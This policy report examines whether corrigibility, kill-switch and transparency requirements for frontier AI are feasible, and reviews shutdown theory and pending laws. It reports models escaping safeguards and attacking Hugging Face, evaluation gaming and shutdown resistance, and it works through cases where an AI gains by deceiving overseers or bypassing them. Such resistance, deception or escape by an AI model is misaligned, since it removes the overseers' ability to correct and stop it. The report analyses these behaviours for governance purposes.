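# The feasibility of deference and transparency requirements for advanced AI

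## The measures proposed and what would make them feasible

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed deference and transparency requirements for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A deference requirement is any rule meant to keep an AI system subject to human correction. It may apply to the system's design, the company that runs it, or the person who oversees a particular decision. A transparency requirement is a duty to give the public, a regulator or an auditor information about a system or its risks.

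Some of the most prominent calls for such rules now come from companies that would have to obey them. On 30 November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. The same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups cannot. This dispute is about whether the rules are wise, which is a separate question from whether they could work.

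### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and the company cannot recall those copies.

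The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use. One firm may be both. But when a bank builds a customer-service tool on another company's model, the bank is the deployer, and it may know very little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. This definition is loose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes such models only as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This number is written as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, but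 it is attractive because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny it to someone in ways that they cannot with a capability, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the world. It might edit files, place an order or hand part of the job to another agent, with little or no human supervision. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it.

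### Five measures

Deference covers three measures that are easy to confuse. Corrigibility is a model's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge, and it has its own theoretical literature. A shutdown capability is a company's technical ability to stop, limit or withdraw a model it runs. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large providers to have one. Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor an AI system's decisions and override them.

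Transparency has two parts, disclosure and verification. Disclosure means that a developer reports on its models, tests and incidents. It often does this in a safety framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a claim is true or whether the developer has met a duty.

Having one of these measures does not guarantee the others. A company might have a working off switch but fail to notice when to use it. A model that accepts every correction does not help a loan applicant if the clerk in charge approves its recommendations without reading them. Some lawmakers do design disclosure and verification together. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, as leaving companies to devise their own risk practices and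 publish the evidence, while government bodies check the claims.

### Four tests of feasibility

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also criticizes the policy instruments that invoke hardware or compute controls, because their drafters assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. The same criticism applies to deference and transparency requirements, where "feasible" can mean at least four things.

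The first condition for feasibility is a requirement precise enough that two competent people would agree on whether a given model or company meets it. This is difficult for terms such as "loss of control," whose definitions differ widely. Bengio and colleagues use the term to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses a much broader definition, which covers a system that pursues, outside structured testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that pursued such a goal by loosening one of its own safety restrictions would meet the bill's definition even if an engineer corrected the problem within a minute, but it would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. A duty to report loss of control might therefore produce more reports than a regulator could handle under the bill's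 definition and none under the other.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to check compliance. This may be trivial when the requirement is to publish a document, since anyone can see whether it is on the website. Checking a model's behaviour is harder, and the difficulty is growing. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often tell tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even a developer acting in good faith could miss a dangerous capability before release.

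Even if a requirement is clear and checkable, no legislature may be willing to adopt it, or no regulator able to enforce it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the policies of seven countries and the European Union (EU), notes that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules. Whether anyone carries out the duty then depends on budgets and mandates. The paper's scores cover only what a policy provides on paper, and it does not treat a written commitment as proof of compliance.

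A rule that slows one company down helps its rivals unless it binds them too, and the same is true of countries. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position. It has since called for common industry standards, so that a firm that takes longer over testing does not lose out to one that hurries.

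A requirement can pass one test of feasibility and fail another. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a safety framework. That duty is easy to write down, a legislature has adopted it, and anyone can check whether the document exists. It is much harder to establish whether the contents are true, and companies' risk reports raise the same problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because a staff survey cited there offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal evaluations and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR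 had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but ordinary readers had only the summary.

Weak verification seems to be common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries' readiness on six dimensions, found the most progress in institutions and organisation, while verification and compliance were among the weaker areas. It is evidently easier to set up an office than to equip it to carry out checks.

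### Feasibility and desirability

None of the four tests shows whether a measure is a good idea. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that a permanent block on powerful models would be unworkable, because Chinese developers are only months behind and release most of their top models with open weights. It also argues that a block would be undesirable, because the intelligence that makes the models dangerous also makes them useful, and because several generations of withheld advances would cause chaos when they were finally released. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other.

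Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, compared what specialists in European AI policy want with what they expect. They used a Policy Delphi, in which researchers question an anonymous panel several times and share the results between rounds to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them. An ordinary Delphi study uses the same process to move the panel towards consensus. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, only three of them from industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, which closed in June; 12 people answered both.

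In the first round, the panellists rated eight statements about the future for probability and desirability on five-point scales. On balance, they favoured six of the eight. Among those six, the gap between desirability and probability was widest for international governance. About 86 per cent of the panel thought it desirable or very desirable that robust global instruments should exist by the end of the decade, while 28 per cent thought it likely or very likely. The average scores for the six were as follows.

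| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust instruments of global AI governance exist by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies for AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure, open-source systems and shared data become a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
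| The risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |

All six measures score higher on desirability than on feasibility. The need for many governments to agree may not explain the gap in the top row, since citizen panels, which the EU could create by itself, have nearly as wide a gap. About 20 people answered each question, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. Respondents agreed more about the pace of AI development, with 81 per cent expecting it to be too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86 per cent thought this undesirable.

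Respondents may doubt that a treaty will come about because they think nobody could verify it, or simply because they think governments do not want one, so a low probability does not necessarily mean that a measure fails a test of feasibility. The answers bear mainly on adoption and enforcement, which the panel also emphasised. In the second round, 84 per cent rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important to keeping the EU's rules future-proof, against 61 per cent for a technology-neutral definition of AI. But these experts were considering a largely finished law. More money for inspectors would not help much where the wording itself is in dispute, as with corrigibility.

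The findings are limited to Europe in mid-2024, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents may have inflated the panel's confidence in formal regulation. Forecasts of this kind can also become outdated quickly. Only three of the 22 first-round panellists thought severe restrictions on large models likely or very likely. In mid-June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, and the company blocked it for everyone because that was the only way to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but few of the panellists would have predicted even a brief restriction on one product.

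In the United States, the main obstacle to adoption is a possible presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks that after the November 2026 elections, an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, and Wiblin suspects that a bill weak enough to win that many votes might not be especially useful.

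### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsors of the Kill Switch bill described a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". They introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed that a combination of its models had attacked the data pipelines of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Agents are especially hard for people to oversee because, as Prabhakar and colleagues observe, an agent can complete several steps and change an external system before a person reviews the result.

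Models also began to play a substantial part in building their successors. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain. METR also warned that its index covers easily verified tasks and so may overstate the real gain. Anthropic's researchers were using the models mostly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

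The speed is itself a problem for anyone drafting rules. If the estimate is right and the pace holds, a law that takes two years to write and bring into force will arrive after nearly four years' worth of progress at the old rate. Much of what it is meant to govern will also have happened inside the company, before there is a released model to report on or a customer who could complain.

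## Requiring an AI system to accept correction

Corrigibility is the deference measure that applies to the model itself. An off switch lets a company stop a model that acts to keep itself running, as long as the model cannot tamper with the switch. A corrigible model would not tamper with the switch even if it could. Researchers have been trying to define this disposition for more than a decade, and a law requiring it would have to choose among their definitions.

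### Two definitions

The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who list four criteria for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
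4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

These criteria require more than obedience. A model that always shuts down when asked would still fail the second criterion if it talked its operators out of asking, and the fourth if it handed its work to another agent that ignores shutdown commands.

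The second criterion concerns what a system is attempting to do, which outsiders cannot see. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore proposed a formal variant based on behaviour and its consequences. They call it shutdown instructability, and it has three conditions:

- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person requests it. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 means that the system and any agents it created are off. The "do" means that the analyst sets the request by hand, so the system has to obey even requests that would never arise in ordinary use.
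- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping looks better than continuing. The system must act so that this holds with probability one, which rules out using threats, lies or concealment to avoid a request.
- Caution: shutting the system down never has an expected value below zero for the person.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It would fail obedience if it opened a new chat window when the user asked it to stop, and vigilance if it misled the user into staying. The caution condition rules out a system that obeys and informs people but makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

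A system that meets all three conditions is guaranteed to have an expected value of at least zero for the person. The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt's example is a system that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because it does more good than harm.

They also show that a system can produce good outcomes without being under its user's control. A chatbot could manipulate its user, ignore the user's instruction, work out what the user really wanted and do that. It would shut down whenever it should, but it would fail a user whose only wish was for it to do as it was told. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, a 2024 paper, uses a weaker definition, under which a system does not resist shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or improperly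 influences the decision.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

Many AI systems are designed to choose actions by how well they serve an objective. Researchers say that such a system "prefers" whichever outcome scores higher on its objective. Soares and colleagues argue that a system with almost any objective has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can usually achieve more of that objective while it is running. It also has an incentive to prevent changes to its objective, because switching to a different one would score poorly on the current one. This holds even if the system can tell that its programmers intended the different objective all along. The argument does not depend on the system having a survival instinct or feelings about being switched off.

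The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from assumptions about rational choice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out these assumptions, including that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and to cause shutdown if it expects to do better switched off.

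Others have tried to show that most possible objectives favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three challenges to the best-known version of this argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The first is that their result concerns avoiding shutdown, which falls short of catastrophe, and the second is that feasible technical fixes could remove the problem. The third and most damaging is that they show what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values, which is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, because developers do not pick objectives at random.

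The theory is therefore a reason to look for shutdown avoidance in real systems, but it cannot predict how often they will avoid shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists research that has since found shutdown resistance in some frontier models.

### Making a system indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues tried to remove an AI system's incentive to resist shutdown in a small mathematical model. In the model, the system takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. A solution would make the system shut down when they press the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The system would also build only agents that obey shutdown commands, and would otherwise do its job.

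The obvious approach is to give the system its normal score if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. However, the size of the reward is hard to set. If it is too small, the system has an incentive to prevent the press. Suppose the system scores 10 for its work and 4 for shutting down, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Its expected score from behaving normally is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If deceiving the programmers lowers its work score to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, its expected score from deception is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the system deceives them.

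A larger reward creates the opposite problem. If the reward is 16, normal behaviour is worth 13. Alarming the programmers might raise the chance of a press to 0.9 while again reducing the value of the work by one point, to 9. That would be worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.3, so the system might do something harmful on purpose to get them to switch it off. With a reward of 10, equal to the value of the work, the system gains nothing from either trick.

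Utility indifference removes an AI system's incentive to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, but Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent system need not keep the shutdown mechanism working and may build agents that ignore the button. Under a later variant, causal indifference, the system prepares both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. This fixes both faults, but the system still has no incentive to keep its overseer properly informed.

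Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception does not work well either, because the system would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the programmers' definition of deception missed. They would rather have a system that never runs this search, since running it is a sign of a design error even if everyone expects the search to fail.

### The off-switch game

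Another idea is to leave the system uncertain about its objective, but Soares and colleagues doubted this would work. They imagined a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The system would have an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

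Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot tries to maximise whatever the human values, but is unsure what that is. It treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misjudged the human's wishes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

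Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A human who never makes a mistake will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the human has information that it lacks.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. Deferring remains the best option until e reaches about 43 per cent, above which the robot does better to switch itself off.

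If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Deferring is better only if e is below about 0.095, so the robot now does better by acting at once than by deferring to a human who is right nine times out of ten.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the human's error rate is below |
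|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and as the human makes more mistakes. Both are likely as systems become more capable, because a more capable system has more reason to be confident and its work is harder for people to judge.

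This would matter less if the robot's confidence were always justified. Suppose it believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, but the true probability is 0.6, and the human errs 20 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that deferring is worth 7.4 and acting 8.5, so it acts. The true values are 3.2 for deferring and −2 for acting, so the robot bypasses the human when it needs correcting.

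Later papers confirm that the original result is fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human will never disable its off switch. If the human is less rational, uncertainty is necessary to keep the robot from disabling the switch, but the paper does not show that it is sufficient.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues show that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and shares its goals, if each can see things the other cannot. For example, if the robot has seen test results that prove an action safe and the human has not, the human may block a good action, so the robot does better to act without asking. Giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait for the human's decision, partly because waiting is itself a signal that changes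 what the human believes. A regulator therefore could not assume that better-informed overseers would always make a system more deferential.

### Incomplete preferences and ranked objectives

Thornley proposes building agents that do not rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent would have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. For example, it might prefer making ten products to making nine before a shutdown at noon, yet have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. It would then have no reason to give up anything to change when it is shut down.

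Lacking a preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will choose whichever option comes with a small bonus, while an agent that lacks a preference may still lack one after the bonus is added. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and four co-authors trained simple agents to move around small grids, giving them less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while pursuing their goal effectively within each run. This shows that training can produce the pattern in a very simple setting, far simpler than that of an agent that writes software or negotiates with people.

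*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also requires the system's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown. Non-Archimedean utilities are scores in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. With ordinary scores, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any fixed penalty for ignoring a human.

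*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a similar ranking. It first proves that no agent that maximises a single ordinary reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' formal conditions in every environment. The proof uses environments where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward, and where the reward mistakenly treats some catastrophes as good.

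Nayebi's alternative has five separate objectives in a fixed order:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent scores +1 on the first objective if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval. The design puts an upper limit on the value of the task, so the designer can give this objective enough weight that no gain on the task could outweigh the loss from acting without approval.

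In a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. Unlike in the original off-switch game, this holds however confident the agent is and however often the human errs. However, the agent must ask before every action, so a software agent that took 500 steps would need somebody to read and approve 500 requests. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good. Guaranteeing a benefit requires the assumption that the human stops harmful actions.

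The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. However, the conditions on the weights can hold only if the agent values each round less than one-ninth as much as the one before. With discounting that steep, the formula multiplies the learning error by more than 400 million after ten rounds. The real failure rate could be far lower than this bound, but the theorem offers little assurance about an agent that works for hours.

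Nayebi then considers agents that an attacker has altered, and proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. It may still be possible to prove that a particular, restricted design is safe.

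Certification becomes possible if it covers only a fixed number of the agent's steps. An inspector could efficiently check whether the agent breaks the rules during those steps, and the developer could prove the result without revealing the model's weights. But the inspector needs a formal description of both the agent and its environment, and nobody has such a description of the internet or a hospital. Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

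### Corrigibility as a legal standard

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the EU's AI Act, which would have made corrigibility a legal requirement for foundation models. That term overlaps heavily with general-purpose models. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), Article 28b would have required providers to show that they had designed their models for "adequate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". They would also have had to test the models extensively and document any remaining risks.

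Another of the Parliament's amendments mentions the risks of delegating control to AI systems, particularly those that can evolve after deployment (European Parliament, 2024). But no one can judge whether a model's corrigibility is "adequate" until someone has chosen a definition.

A model might argue with its operator for ten minutes and then shut down. It passes the weak definition because it does shut down. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the result depends on whether the argument kept the operator from requesting a shutdown that the facts warranted. Under Soares and colleagues' criteria, it depends on whether the model was trying to manipulate the operator. Two competent inspectors could watch the same exchange and disagree about whether the model met either of these two standards.

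The final Act, adopted in 2024, has no equivalent phrase in its main duties for general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 require documentation from providers and, for the models that pose the greatest risks, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity. Most of these are company actions that an inspector can check. That may help explain why corrigibility disappeared, although this is an inference from the two texts, not a reason the legislators gave.

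Companies have also written their own rules. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. The model may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not resist shutdown or use deception or sabotage to get its way. The constitution gives this kind of safety priority over the model's broader ethical judgement.

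OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in late 2025, uses a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions rank above those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions rank above users'. The model may pursue only goals that follow from these instructions, and must not treat self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in their own right.

Both documents would have a model accept shutdown. Anthropic's describes a model that has its own views but refrains from acting on them in certain ways, while OpenAI's is meant to keep a model from developing goals of its own. A law could require companies to publish such rules and follow them in training. This requirement would be much easier to specify than corrigibility itself, but it would regulate what a company aims for, and the model might still turn out differently.

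### Whether a test can establish the disposition

Carey and Everitt's definition lets an inspector test behaviour without examining the model's internal workings. But certification is difficult, partly because vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the person, which nobody can write down in full. If somebody could, the developer could build a system to pursue it, and instructions would be much less useful. Shutdown instructability also depends on the person using the model. A model might be shutdown instructable with an expert who spots its mistakes but not with a tired novice, so a certificate for the model alone would mean little.

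The definition also requires certainty. If a model obeys all 3,000 shutdown requests in a test, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that it disobeys fewer than about one in 1,000. At that rate, it could still disobey up to about 1,000 of a million requests. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in the test.

That assumption is increasingly doubtful because models now recognise tests more often. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. On this view, models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. Reading a model's written reasoning may help reveal the difference, but only while that reasoning remains informative.

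The statement may be too pessimistic about future experiments, since researchers can try to make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. Still, the statement identifies a flaw that more testing of the same kind will not fix, because a model that defers only when it detects a test would produce the same results as one that always defers.

The directors of the UK government's AI Security Institute, a research body, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell added that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The techniques may still work, but a regulator could not now rely on them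 to certify a much stronger model.

The letter also warned that control might weaken during development because models may soon write more code and run more experiments than people can check, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Companies would then have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that these systems missed could affect the next generation of models. This matters for the requirement that a corrigible system build only corrigible successors. The directors acknowledged that they did not know when or how much progress would speed up, and much of their data came from the developers.

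According to Business Standard, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could become difficult to control if people can no longer understand its decisions. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the system would still be obedient, but the human would no longer be vigilant.

### Misuse and the interests of AI systems

A fully deferential system serves whoever controls it, so a thief can retrain a stolen model for fraud, and a government can turn one against its opponents. Carey and Everitt accept that human control does not solve every problem. They note that users may make harmful requests, so designers need to limit what users can demand. They suggest that control through a democratic process might be better, though it could also produce inappropriate requests.

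An AI system can accept correction without carrying out every order. It can refuse to help with a fraud and still allow its operators to shut it down. Allowing shutdown is fairly safe, because a malicious person who can only stop a model can do little harm unless the model is running something like a power grid. Retraining is more dangerous because it could remove the model's refusals. A corrigibility requirement would therefore have to specify who may correct a model and how they prove their authority, and companies would have to protect the model's weights from theft. These measures would not restrain a company's own leaders, who would need outside limits.

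Some AI systems may also have interests of their own, now or in the future. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that denying such systems any legal standing could make people less safe, because a capable system with its own goals has little to lose by attacking first if humans may switch it off or alter it at will. They propose giving AI systems basic rights to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict.

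Their argument applies to systems whose goals already conflict with ours. Corrigibility researchers aim to avoid building such systems, and Soares and colleagues warn against building one that wants to resist its creators but cannot. If this research succeeds, the incentive to strike first does not arise. If it fails, legally requiring deference will not make a system deferential. Bargaining may then be worth considering, although a contract restrains a powerful system only if someone can enforce it.

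Even if deference is stable, a moral objection remains: shutting down a system that has interests, or changing its goals, might wrong it. A temporary shutdown is easier to defend because a company that keeps the weights can run the model again, whereas people might never regain control of a system that escaped. Retraining is harder to justify on those grounds because it may remove the preferences that gave the system a reason to object.

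## Requiring companies to be able to shut a system down

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it by cutting off users' access or halting the program, whether or not the model is corrigible. Even a corrigible model may keep running for hours if nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop it.

A shutdown requirement is easier to check than corrigibility, because an inspector can order a drill and time it. Companies are already building ways to stop their systems in an emergency, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but there is no single off switch, because the strongest systems run across many computers. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue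 system that has changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch that relied on those passwords would fail, so a company needs controls that the model cannot reach. A drill with a cooperative model would not show whether the model could reach those controls.

### California's earlier attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, as well as the model and any derivatives, such as retrained versions, that the developer controlled. Developers also had to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that governments could use, although developers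 would have controlled the switch.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He added that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His objections were mostly about which models the bill covered, not the shutdown duty, but SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no such duty.

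### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is now before the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. It would give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain four technical capabilities:

1. Stop inference, the process of running a trained model to produce outputs.
2. End users' access to the system.
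3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department thinks might lead to a serious incident or break the law or the terms of service.
4. Shut the system down.

The U.S. House bill does not explain how the fourth capability differs from the first. The fourth evidently does not include deleting the model, because a company under a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention halting training, so a company might argue that it only needs to be able to shut down models already in use.

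The department must consider a graduated framework when it writes the rules, though it need not adopt one. The mildest measures would slow the model's output, limit access or reduce the model's computing power. Stronger ones would disable a particular capability, suspend the system or shut it down. The company might also have to move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

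The bill covers companies that operate a model above a cost threshold, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earn enough revenue from it. It exempts those that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The department's emergency power depends on a "covered incident". There are four kinds, and each counts only if it happens outside structured testing:

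- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

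A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress. Under the bill, companies that failed to meet their duties would face daily fines.

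A company would have 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not decide within five days, the petition would fail automatically. A company that filed at the last moment might spend a week offline and never receive an answer. Companies would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

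The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, a member would have to reintroduce it. In September, senators announced a separate bill that proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

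### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident

According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, then-unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They escaped an internal cybersecurity test and reached a database that held the solutions. The sponsors' press release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as addressing the problems this incident caused, but the bill's wording makes that doubtful.

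OpenAI would probably count as a covered company, since it sells access to its models on a large scale. However, the revenue has to come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, the law wouldn't cover any new model until it had a year of sales. The department could avoid this by counting a company's models together.

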